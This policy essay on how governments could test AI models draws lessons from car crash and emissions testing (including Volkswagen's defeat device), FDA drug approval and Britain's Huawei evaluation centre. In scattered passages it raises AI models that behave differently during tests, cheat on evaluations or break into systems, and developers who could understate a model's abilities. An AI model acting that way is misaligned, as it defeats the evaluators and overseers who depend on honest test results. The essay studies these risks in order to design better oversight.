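One could also argue that these tests took place in the real world. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the exemption for development does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But that rule concerns AI systems, and the developers did not intend their agents to attack real targets.

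The dispute affects testing as well as fines. Under the official's reading, the Commission can act after a model escapes but cannot check beforehand whether the developer's containment works. Under the narrower reading, it may be unable to test a frontier model until the model goes on sale, whereas AISI often gets to test models earlier by asking.

### Can the Commission buy the capacity it lacks?

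Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office has too few resources for its job and that qualified evaluators are rare. If so, the office would have to rely on what developers tell it. The AI Act already requires some of this reliance, since the Commission can test a model for compliance only after finding the developer's documents insufficient.

The threat of a fine for lying makes those documents more reliable, but it doesn't help much when an honest developer is bad at testing. If a company truthfully reports that its model failed a biology test, an official who has never run such a test might not think to ask whether the company tried fine-tuning the model.

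The usual reply to doubts about the Commission's expertise is that it can buy or borrow the skills. It already has contractors, can appoint members of its scientific panel as evaluators without a public call, and can keep a standing list of other experts. It can also use AISI's testing software for free. With these resources, a small office could run a serious evaluation.

The July regulation may shrink the pool of experts available to the Commission. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contract the expert has had with the model's developer, or any other developer, in at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider any previous evaluations the expert has done for the Commission. Many of the best evaluators earn their living by testing models for AI companies, and experience with the Commission would normally be an advantage. The regulation still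 lets the Commission choose these people, but a developer that disliked the results could use their past contracts to attack the evaluation.

Even when contractors run the tests, the AI Office needs technical staff who can decide which version of a model to demand, how much computing power the tests need, and whether the contractor tried hard enough to get the model to succeed. A few dozen are probably enough if most of them are not busy with other work.

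The Commission could become less dependent on developers without testing every model. Each year it could choose one or two and check the developer's claims thoroughly, much as a tax authority audits a small share of returns. Developers would not know which claims the Commission planned to check, so they would have reason to take care over all of them. The Commission has the legal power and probably the staff to do this now for models already on sale. But developers have little reason to expect an evaluation until the Commission completes its first one.

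## Crash tests and emissions tests for cars

Carmakers in the United States have expected government tests since 1968. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now tests how well cars protect people in crashes, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tests their exhaust. NHTSA tests cars that are already on sale, whereas a carmaker needs the EPA's approval before it can sell a car. Volkswagen still cheated the EPA's seemingly stricter system for about seven years.

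### Crash standards that makers certify themselves

NHTSA sets binding minimum standards for brakes, seat belts, roof strength and other features. Carmakers certify that their cars meet these standards and can sell them without needing the agency's approval. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* explains that each year officials choose some models, buy them from ordinary dealers and send them to independent laboratories. The laboratories therefore test the same cars customers would get, and the maker cannot prepare a special one.

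The laboratories follow detailed procedures that NHTSA publishes, so carmakers can run the same tests. But NHTSA can change the procedures without notice, and they are sometimes less strict than the standard. A carmaker that designs a car only to pass the published procedure may still break the law.

If a car seems to fail, the maker can examine it, check how the laboratory calibrated its instruments and question the staff. NHTSA may then write to the maker to say it should recall the car. If the maker does not, the agency can hold a public hearing and make a final finding against the maker. The procedures have to be exact partly because a company has many chances to dispute a result.

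NHTSA (2020) confirmed that a maker can certify a car without ensuring that the agency's procedures can test it, so the agency may be unable to test unusual designs. A law that copied this approach for AI would need to add a duty to make models testable, like the EU's rules on access and connection speed.

### Star ratings and the insurers' institute

NHTSA also publishes crash ratings of up to five stars, because a minimum standard doesn't show buyers which of two legal cars is safer. The website PolicyRisk advises people to check these ratings before they buy. A car with a poor rating can still be sold as long as it meets the standards.

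The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a private body, also rates cars. Insurers founded it in 1959 and still fund it, so it doesn't depend on carmakers for money. Insurers want safer cars because they bear much of the cost of crashes. The institute has no legal powers, but it crashes cars, rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and publishes the results. According to *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023), some of the safety features that carmakers adopted under pressure from these ratings later became the basis for federal rules.

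The institute has also tested for dangers that the government's crash tests did not cover. In 2012 it added a "small overlap" test, in which only a front corner of the car hits the barrier (IIHS, *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, 2023). It began with the driver's side and has a separate test for the passenger's side. Without the second test, a carmaker could earn a good rating by strengthening only the driver's side, leaving the passenger badly protected.

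Drivers of cars that do well in the institute's tests are less likely to die in real crashes. IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011) found that in left-side crashes, drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor, and drivers of cars rated acceptable were 64% less likely. All the cars had side airbags, so airbags alone can't explain the difference. For the institute's original frontal test, IIHS's *About our tests* puts the reduction at 46% in head-on crashes between similar vehicles.

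The small overlap test has a weaker link with deaths than the other tests. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* found that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of cars rated poor. The figure was 11% for acceptable cars and 5% for marginal ones, and the 5% could be due to chance. Small overlap crashes are only one kind of frontal crash, which probably explains part of the difference. Both the side-crash and small overlap studies adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. They may still overstate how much the better-rated cars reduce deaths, because careful drivers may be more likely to choose a car with a good rating.

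It is harder to show that the ratings caused makers to build safer cars. IIHS estimates that five of its tests have saved nearly 50,000 lives, based on death rates in cars with good and worse ratings. The 1996 Chevrolet Blazer was rated poor, for example, while Blazers built since 2019 are rated good. But makers would surely have improved some designs in those 23 years without ratings, and the estimate comes from the organisation that runs the tests. The true number may be well below 50,000, but it is unlikely to be close to zero, because makers knew which tests buyers would hear about and had good reason to design for them.

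A test also becomes less useful once most cars pass it, and AI benchmarks lose their value in the same way. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* found that the test data were still strongly associated with drivers' deaths, even though at least 75% of the cars had reached the "good" range on most measurements. The researchers suggested that the institute demand better results.

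### How the EPA checks makers' figures

To sell a car in the United States, a maker needs a certificate from the EPA for each "test group", a set of models with similar engines and emission controls. The maker applies with results from its own tests. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) describes the five standard tests, which cover city driving, highway driving, aggressive driving, hot days with the air conditioning on, and cold weather. The car runs on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that imitates road resistance, while instruments analyse its exhaust. In the main city test, the driver follows a published pattern of speeds for 1,874 seconds, or about half an hour. Because the pattern is published, any laboratory can repeat the test, but engineers can also work out what signals the car's computer will receive during it.

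The EPA's laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, repeats some of these tests to confirm the carmakers' results. According to TransportPolicy's *US: Compliance and Enforcement*, the laboratory has checked about 15% of test groups in a typical year. It picked two-thirds of them at random and targeted the rest, mostly because they used new technology or designs.

Suppose that a maker submits false results for one test group a year, and the EPA picks 10% of groups at random. The chance that the EPA checks that maker's false results at least once in seven years is

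1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52%

When targeted tests are included, the EPA checks 15% of groups and the chance rises to about 68%. Those are decent odds of catching a company that made up its figures, but the checks would not catch a car that emits less whenever it is tested.

Carmakers generally own the new cars that the EPA tests, according to EPA's *Private Vehicle Testing*, so the agency lacks the protection that NHTSA gets by buying from dealers. The EPA partly makes up for this by borrowing about 150 cars a year from private owners, usually when the cars are two or three years old. Carmakers must also test customers' cars, at about 10,000 and 50,000 miles.

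A test can also go wrong if the maker supplies an incorrect figure. To set up the rollers, the laboratory needs the car's "road load", the force of air and tyre resistance on it. If the figure is too low, the test is easier and the car appears cleaner and more efficient than it is. When the EPA audited makers' road-load figures, it found violations that led to a $100 million penalty.

### How Volkswagen cheated

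In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers began work on a diesel engine for the American market, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx) were coming in. These gases contribute to asthma and other lung diseases. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the engineers realised that they could not build an engine that both met the limits and attracted enough buyers. They decided to cheat with software that recognised the EPA's published tests.

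Volkswagen's software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. If these matched an emissions test, the car ran its emission controls in full. Otherwise it cut them back sharply. American regulations call such a feature a "defeat device".

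By 2012, parts were failing in some of the cars, and the engineers suspected the cars were spending too much time in test mode. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also had the software check the steering angle to make detection more reliable. Volkswagen installed the change in customers' cars as a software update and told regulators the update would help with durability and emissions.

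### Three cars on the road

Meanwhile, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, had commissioned West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on American roads. The contract was worth about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California, through cities, along highways and up and down a mountain. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also went through the standard city test in a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator.

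| Car | NOx on the five routes, compared with the federal limit | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km |
| C | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on the mountain route | Not tested |

The limit works out at about 0.043 grams per kilometre, so both of the cars that went to the laboratory passed easily. At the low end of its range, car A emitted

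15 × 0.043 / 0.022 ≈ 29

times as much on the road as in the laboratory, and at the high end about 68 times as much. The engines were already warm when the road tests began. Cold engines usually emit more NOx, and the laboratory test includes a cold start, so the difference in temperature should have made the road results look better.

Car C cleaned its exhaust with the same basic technology as car B and met the limit on most routes, so the technology could work outside a laboratory. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned that their conclusions applied only to these three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified cars A and B as Volkswagens.

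CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen to explain the results. For about 18 months, its employees blamed innocent technical faults, while CARB tested more cars and asked more specific questions. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on 3 September 2015, according to a letter from CARB (2015). On 18 September the EPA issued a notice of violation. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that the notice covered about 482,000 cars that emitted up to 40 times the NOx limit.

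By January 2017, Volkswagen had agreed to American penalties and settlements worth about $20 billion. It also had to start testing its own cars with the kind of portable instruments that had exposed it.

### What the EPA missed and what it changed

The EPA told its inspector general that diesels were too small a share of the market to deserve special attention, that Volkswagen had hidden the software, and that the laboratory's checks had relied entirely on the standard tests. Outside experts told the inspector general that there had been no clear warning sign. That seems generous to the EPA, which had been finding defeat devices since 1973 and had caught Volkswagen in 1974. Roadside sensors in Colorado had also picked up unusual emissions from Volkswagens before the West Virginia study, but the EPA used such data only occasionally.

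A week after the notice, the EPA told carmakers that it might now test any car under any conditions a driver could reasonably encounter. It began "special testing," which includes variations on the standard tests, new tests, and on-road measurements. CARB also told carmakers that it would toughen its tests of diesels.

The new methods soon uncovered more suspected cheating. CARB ran an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg through unfamiliar test cycles and found signs of it in Volkswagen's larger engines. On 2 November the EPA issued another notice, for cars that emitted up to nine times the limit. Volkswagen then admitted that all its 3-litre diesels sold in the United States since 2009 had a defeat device, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of using a defeat device in Jeep and Ram diesels.

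ICCT (2014) published road measurements from 15 diesel cars a year before the scandal, when a European Commission working group was already preparing to make road tests part of the EU's approval process. The EPA could have adopted road tests earlier.

The inspector general judged special testing effective but worried that it might not last. Compliance staffing had stayed flat while applications and cars on the road increased, and the EPA had no written procedure for when to use special tests. A manager short of money could have quietly dropped them. The EPA agreed to write the procedures down.

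### What carries over to AI

A government AI tester could copy NHTSA and buy ordinary accounts without revealing who it is. It could then compare the public model with the version the developer supplied for testing. If the public version gave dangerous help that the supplied one refused, the tester would know its earlier results no longer applied. Unless the model is open-weight, buying an account is less secure than buying a car, because the developer still runs the model on its own computers and could recognise the account or change the model overnight.

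The Volkswagen case is also a strong argument for secret and varied tests. Even honest carmakers tune their cars to the standard tests, and the inspector general noted that the gap between test results and real emissions tends to widen over time. The EPA publishes its limits and standard tests but doesn't tell carmakers what its special tests will be. De Mooy similarly proposes publishing the threshold for the classified American hacking tests but keeping the methods secret.

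Measuring AI in real use is harder than putting instruments in a car. The best evidence is in users' private conversations, which the developer holds. A regulator could have the developer run an agreed classifier on a random sample of conversations and report how often the model gave dangerous help, so that the regulator never sees the conversations. It could also use cruder data, such as complaints and incident reports, to decide what to test next. The Colorado readings were also crude, but they could have directed the EPA to the right cars.

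The outside researchers in West Virginia did not need Volkswagen's consent, because anyone can get a car and drive it. Outsiders can similarly study an AI model that is on sale, but not one that its developer keeps in-house. The researchers also had government help. CARB's laboratory supplied the official measurements that made the road results so striking, and the regulators had the authority to keep pressing Volkswagen until it confessed. A government testbed could lend its computers and private tests to outside researchers and follow up on what they find.

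### Where the comparison fails

A car's design usually stays much the same for years, so the EPA can borrow a three-year-old car and learn something about thousands of others still on the road. AI developers change or replace their models within months, so a test result goes out of date much sooner. The difference is shrinking as cars depend more on software. Volkswagen's 2014 software update, for example, changed how cars behaved after customers had bought them.

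The lack of records is a bigger problem. The insurers' institute can check its ratings against thousands of deaths, and the EPA can measure NOx in grams. There is no record of how often highly rated and poorly rated AI models have contributed to a pandemic, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of testing. Frazier, who wants an AI testing body modelled on the insurers' institute, accepts that AI's gravest harms may develop slowly and be hard even for experts to understand. Frazier suggests that AI insurers might help pay for the testing body, but insurers set prices from past losses and would lack the same data. Records of more common harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, would be easier to collect and could at least show whether tests for those harms work.

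Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote their defeat device, so investigators could look for the people responsible and threaten them with prison. An AI model may learn to behave differently during tests without anyone at the company intending it, and heavy fines would do less to prevent that.

NHTSA can reasonably wait to test cars until they are on sale because a badly designed car harms people one crash at a time, and its maker can recall the remaining cars. A developer can withdraw a closed model even faster than a carmaker can recall a car, but withdrawing it is too late if the model has already helped someone make a biological weapon.

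## Drug approval in the United States

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company, not the FDA, runs and pays for the trials, under a plan it has discussed with the FDA, and FDA staff examine the data. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this "approval regulation": the regulator makes a company run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company can take the next step. A similar system for AI would be an alternative to a state testbed. Developers would supply the evidence, and officials would have to be good at checking it.

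The FDA gained this power gradually. Under a 1906 law, the government could act against a drug only after it went on sale. In 1937, a medicine containing an untested toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required a safety review before sale. Since 1962, companies have also had to prove that their drugs work.

### From animal tests to the pharmacy

A company first tests a new drug on animals. The FDA must then grant the drug "investigational" status before human trials can begin. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes three phases of these trials. Phase 1 usually involves fewer than 100 people and lasts several months, while researchers look for a safe dose. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug for up to two years, which gives a first idea of whether it works. Phase 3 involves up to 3,000 people, lasts one to four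 years, and provides most of the evidence on benefits and side effects.

The company then sends the FDA its trial results, manufacturing data and proposed label. FDA specialists in medicine, chemistry, statistics and pharmacology write separate assessments, and the agency sometimes consults a committee of outside experts and patients. It then approves the drug or asks for more evidence. The FDA posts its reviewers' assessments of approved drugs, so outsiders can see more of the reasoning behind its decisions than they can see behind most government AI tests.

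Even a large trial can miss rare side effects. Suppose that 3,000 people take a drug that causes a fatal reaction in one user in 10,000. The chance that nobody in the trial has the reaction is

0.9999^3,000 ≈ 74%

If a million people later took the drug, about 100 of them would die. The FDA therefore collects reports of harm after a drug goes on sale, and can require new warnings, remove the drug from the market or order further studies. Companies are slow to finish those studies because they have much less reason to hurry once a drug is approved. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, the companies had completed 26 and submitted another eight for review.

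### Why the FDA can rely on companies' data

Drug companies have an obvious interest in making their results look good. The FDA limits their opportunities by settling a trial's endpoints, the outcomes it will measure, before the trial starts. Suppose a company tests a useless drug and measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one does is

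1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A company that could choose its endpoint after the trial could probably present a useless drug as a success, but if it has to name one endpoint in advance, its chance of doing so is only 5%.

An AI developer that wants its model to look safe could similarly run a hacking test with several prompts, sets of tools and computing budgets, then report the version in which the model did worst. If the developer had to file a plan before testing, a regulator could see which settings it had chosen and ask why it had left out others that might raise the model's score.

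Advance agreement also requires the regulator to keep its word. BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind ahead* reports that over the past two years the FDA has reversed guidance it gave companies under earlier leaders, and that some of its advice changed again after senior officials left in spring 2026.

The FDA also checks the data behind a company's summary. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the agency has legal powers to obtain trial results, patient data and in some cases internal emails, and it can inspect a company at any stage. It can also seize products, impose fines and pursue criminal charges.

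These powers would achieve little without staff to use them. The FDA spent $1.76 billion and 5,153 staff-years on reviewing prescription drugs in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Financial Report to Congress*. By comparison, the EU AI Office's safety and compliance units have 71 people. The FDA has been shrinking, though. Its wider human drugs programme, which includes generic drugs, fell from 8,057 staff-years in 2025 to 6,929 in 2026, a cut of 14%, according to its latest budget request.

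Companies accept all this because the FDA can refuse to approve a drug. Carpenter and Ezell explain that the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than a company would require if it could launch a product without approval, so companies do more testing than they otherwise would. Companies also earn more from new drugs than old ones, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. AI developers release new models far more often than drug companies release new drugs, so a regulator that could refuse approval would have similar influence over them.

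### The case for approving AI models

*Safe before sale* argues for applying much of this approach to foundation models. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, and its main example is medical software in the FDA's highest risk class. The Ada Lovelace Institute concludes that foundation models need similar oversight because it considers them at least as complex as these products and more novel, with potentially severe risks and far more users.

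Its central proposal is that developers should have to show that a model is acceptably safe, whereas at present outsiders have to show that it is harmful. The best time for a regulator to decide is after a risk has become identifiable but before it can spread. The institute would therefore require regulators to approve a foundation model before it goes on the market, since thousands of other products may come to depend on it. Developers would need a second approval for high-risk uses such as medicine. They would also have to notify regulators of large training runs, and regulators would examine the most important safety evidence themselves instead of relying on a paid auditor's conclusions.

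The institute acknowledges that the FDA's methods suit products with narrow uses, and that one set of clinical trials can cost tens of millions of dollars, which only large companies can afford. A bigger difficulty is that nobody has yet settled what would prove that a model is safe. A strict regulator might therefore have to refuse every frontier model, while a lenient one would approve models on weak evidence and give customers false confidence.

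### Why the fit is poor

Carpenter and Ezell first point out that an AI model is harder to define as a product than a drug is. A drug's molecule stays the same, so the FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients. Developers and customers keep changing AI models by training them further or giving them new tools, and it is unclear when a changed model becomes a new one. The FDA has partly solved this problem for medical software by letting makers agree on a plan for future changes and then update the product without a new approval. That could work for a developer's own updates, but not for changes made by people who download an open-weight model.

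The harms of AI are also less well understood than those of drugs. Researchers know how to detect liver damage from a drug, how often it is likely to occur and what it may lead to. For some diseases, the FDA approves most or all new drugs on the basis of "surrogate endpoints", such as tumour growth, which stand in for what patients care about, such as survival. AI evaluators use proxy tasks similarly. Doctors can check whether patients whose tumours shrink live longer, but nobody has comparable records linking test scores to AI catastrophes. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that testers tend to study the dangers they have already imagined. For example, the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

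This objection is weaker for hacking, where testers can watch a model take over a realistic network.

Carpenter and Ezell's third concern is that AI risks can spread. A failed drug usually sits on a shelf, but thieves can copy an unreleased model, and a developer in a country with weak rules can cause harm worldwide. This is a good argument against relying on approval before sale, but drug companies also need permission earlier, before they begin human trials. An AI regulator could similarly require permission before a developer's staff use a new model as an agent. Such a rule could have covered the internal model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

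Finally, many organisations develop, adapt, host and sell AI. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not know enough about it to test it properly. The FDA gets help from doctors, who control prescriptions, and from insurers, who rarely pay for unapproved drugs, but AI regulators have no such help yet. However, Carpenter and Ezell accept that enforcement could be practical if only a few large companies can afford to develop the most advanced models.

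They don't rule out approval, but they expect governments to learn from lighter rules first, as American drug regulators did for decades. They admit that the worst AI disasters might leave no chance to apply the lesson.

### Evidence rules without a licence

Most of these objections concern deciding whether a model is safe enough to sell. They apply much less to rules about evidence, which, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, don't require an approval system. A law could make developers file test plans in advance, keep full transcripts, admit inspectors and report incidents, with penalties for false data. The EU can already demand documents and fine developers for misleading answers. Access to transcripts would be particularly useful for catching models that cheat.

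Without the power to refuse approval, the regulator would have to let a developer release a model even after reading alarming results. The developer would also have little reason to test beyond the legal minimum. The regulator could partly make up for this by publishing its opinion of each developer's evidence, so that large customers could demand better evidence.

A state laboratory would still be useful even if officials had excellent access to developers' data. A drug company that runs a careless trial may fail to show that its drug works, so it has good reason to run the trial well. A developer testing for dangerous abilities can benefit from carelessness, because a model that hasn't been tested thoroughly will look safer. Drug companies face a similar temptation when they look for side effects. An official reading the test transcripts might notice that the developer made a weak attempt,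 but couldn't tell what a better one would have found.

A state laboratory could repeat a sample of the developer's tests with stronger elicitation and add held-out questions. It could also run the same tests on rival models, which no developer is well placed to do.

The FDA also has a research laboratory, the National Center for Toxicological Research. It received $72 million in 2026, about 1% of the agency's budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). The administration wants to move it to another health agency. A regulator that gets most of its evidence from companies can manage with a small laboratory, but an AI regulator would probably need to spend a larger share of its budget on one because methods for testing AI are unsettled.

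### Whether industry fees weaken review

Drug companies pay for most of the FDA's work on their products. Congress first allowed the agency to charge them for reviews in 1992. Fees covered 7% of the cost of reviewing prescription drugs in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024), and 77% in 2025. In 2026, fees provided $1.81 billion of the human drugs programme's $2.50 billion budget. They also provided just over half of the agency's total budget.

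Critics worry that reviewers will be lenient with the companies that fund them, but the fee system has some protection against this. Companies pay the application fee when they apply, whatever the FDA later decides, and about four-fifths of the fee money comes from yearly charges on approved drugs. A formula sets the total the FDA aims to collect, so approving one more drug does not raise the target. Steven Grossman, a consultant quoted by BioSpace, says the money buys faster reviews and more reviewers but does not buy approval.

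Reviews did get faster. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) reports that they took more than 29 months on average in 1992, and the median time to approval is now 12 months for ordinary applications and eight for urgent ones. The Chamber lobbies for business and strongly supports the fees, but money for thousands of extra staff plausibly explains much of the improvement.

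Companies have more influence over how the FDA works than over any single decision. Every five years, they negotiate with the agency over its deadlines and other goals, and Congress has generally accepted the resulting deal unchanged. The current law expires in September 2027, and the proposed replacement took more than a year to negotiate, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). Gingery (2026) reported in *PDUFA VIII* that industry also proposed changes to the FDA's funding formula. Some of what companies want may also improve safety. Under the new deal, the FDA would prioritize reviewing plans for the most important trials before they begin (Mondaq, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026).

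These accounts offer little evidence that fees make reviews worse. The Congressional Research Service reports the critics' concern without testing it. The Ada Lovelace Institute says that oversight finds more problems when it depends less on industry, but supports this with studies of financial auditors. Those findings may not apply to the FDA, because a drug company can't replace it the way a company can replace an auditor it dislikes.

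The evidence of conflicts is better for the FDA's outside advisers. The institute reports that about a quarter of advisory committee members had conflicts of interest, though the figure comes from a 2008 article. It also describes how the consultancy McKinsey advised the FDA on opioids while drug companies were paying McKinsey to help sell them. These cases justify strict rules for advisers, but they don't show that fees changed a reviewer's decision.

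Pressure can also come from politicians. A new programme promises decisions within months to companies that agree, for example, to make drugs more affordable or manufacture them in the United States. The FDA admitted 18 products to the programme in 2025. Reviewers could feel pushed to hurry even if taxpayers funded the whole agency.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants compulsory fees to fund AI regulators, as they do the FDA. If five leading developers each paid $20 million a year, the fees would raise $100 million, ten times the current budget of the American testing centre. A regulator funded this way would also be more independent than an evaluator whom the developer chooses and pays. Congress should set the amount and keep developers from bargaining over how long tests may take. It could also copy the rule that the FDA can collect fees only if it spends a minimum amount of public money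 on drug reviews, so that the government doesn't withdraw its share.

An AI regulator would still be more exposed to the loss of a single payer than the FDA, which collected yearly fees on 2,781 drug products in 2025. If five companies paid equal fees, the regulator would lose a fifth of its fee income if one left the market or refused to pay during a dispute. The FDA aims to keep 10 to 14 weeks of spending in reserve. An AI regulator would need a larger reserve, or enough public money to keep testing a company's models while the company withheld its fee.

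## Britain's evaluation centre for Huawei equipment

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to test the Chinese telecoms company's equipment. Huawei paid the centre's whole cost and employed its staff, going further than the drug companies that help fund the FDA. The centre is the closest precedent for continuous state-supervised testing of AI models because its staff examined complex, constantly changing software from a supplier the British government did not fully trust. A government-led board published an annual report on the centre from 2015 to 2021.

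### Who ran the centre

In 2003, the telecoms company BT told officials that Huawei wanted to supply part of a £10 billion upgrade to its network. Officials did not tell ministers until 2006, a year after BT had signed the contract, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). They had known the government could intervene, but thought that doing so would be too expensive and too damaging diplomatically. As other operators began buying from Huawei, the government persuaded the company to set up the centre.

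The government's plan also relied on operators to design networks that would be hard to attack through Huawei's equipment, and on GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, to check the centre's findings. Using the centre was voluntary, and in 2013 two of the five operators with Huawei equipment did not use it.

The committee had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre. It described the real arrangement as "self-policing" and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff. The UK National Security Adviser rejected that idea in *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). Huawei had secrecy agreements with hundreds of its suppliers, which would have complicated an outsider's access to the code. Taxpayers might also have been liable for losses if GCHQ had put itself between Huawei and its customers.

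The Adviser proposed an oversight board instead, which began work in 2014. GCHQ's head of cyber security chaired it, and kept the role after becoming chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's cyber arm. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came mostly from government departments and telecoms companies. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say in a dispute. GCHQ also led the selection of the centre's senior managers, and staff had to pass the same vetting as intelligence officers. Each year the government paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check that the centre could work independently of Huawei's head office.

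### Was it the same code?

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler then translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that a device runs. The centre's analysis of Huawei's source code was useful to British operators only if that code had produced the binaries in their networks.

The centre tried to build each product itself to check that the source code it had examined was the code behind the software Huawei released. Staff recreated Huawei's tools and settings, compiled the code and compared the result with the released version. The two didn't have to be identical, but staff had to be able to explain any differences. Engineers call a successful match "binary equivalence". Software that passes this check may still be insecure.

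The centre first attempted a match in 2011. The attempt failed because Huawei's head office had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017, so the centre worked from incomplete material for most of its first seven years.

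The full code also revealed that Huawei's own engineers could not reliably rebuild their products. The computers they used contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of their outdated tools could produce different binaries from the same code. By mid-2018, Huawei and the centre had made the build repeatable for one of four trial products. Operators could not install that version because it depended on other software that their networks did not have.

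The centre had matched eight builds by the end of 2019, and Huawei promised to make matching possible for all network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. But Huawei was doing this as a special project for Britain. The NCSC wanted matching to be a routine result of how Huawei built software, and doubted that the improvement would last.

### From sufficient to limited assurance

The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in its *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". The Register called this a clean bill of health in *Huawei networking kit gets the green light from Blighty's spooks* (2015). The board reached the same conclusion in *Annual Report 2016* (2016) and *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017).

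In July 2018, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* lowered the verdict to "only limited assurance". The main reasons were the missing code, the failed rebuilds, and software from an outside supplier that would soon lose its normal support. The board had described the first two problems in 2017 but did not lower its verdict until the following year.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes how the centre compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base stations, which connect phones to the network. The newer version was supposed to include Huawei's improvements, and it did include some. The older one contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions, while the newer one had six copies in two versions. But the newer software still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back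 to 2006.

Huawei's rules also told programmers to copy data with "safe" functions, which check that the data will fit in the space available. Without that check, an attacker can send too much data and overwrite other parts of memory. On one circuit board that handled outside traffic, the centre found more than 5,000 direct uses of safe functions from one family and more than 600 of unsafe ones. The unsafe share was

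600 / (5,000 + 600) ≈ 11%

In some places, programmers had given an unsafe function the name of a safe one, so anyone checking the source code for unsafe functions by name would have missed it. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

With 38 staff, the centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects, but an accidental flaw can be as useful to a spy as a planted one. The centre found no deliberate backdoor, but that is weak evidence that none existed. GCHQ had told the Intelligence and Security Committee that nobody could search more than a million lines of code and be sure of finding everything.

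### What Huawei repaired

Huawei was much better at fixing particular faults than at changing how it wrote software. The unsupported component was an old operating system that ran on a very large number of circuit boards in British networks. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards. In 2020 they dealt with another 35%, and a further 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left 25% still to be dealt with, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021).

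In 2019, the centre found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks, and operators had to take what the board called "extraordinary action" to protect themselves. Huawei fixed the flaws on time, but its fix added a command that could switch off other protections. The NCSC then told Huawei to rewrite the faulty code completely. Huawei rewrote some of it, and by the end of 2020 it had repaired all the original flaws.

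The underlying problems were harder to fix. GCHQ had demanded proper control of code and build tools in 2010. In 2016 the centre described serious failures in this area. Huawei rejected the findings, but later work confirmed them. Huawei promised in 2018 to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, but the board never saw a convincing plan. In 2021 the board concluded that the quality of Huawei's products had shown "no overall improvement" during the previous year.

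### The decision to remove Huawei

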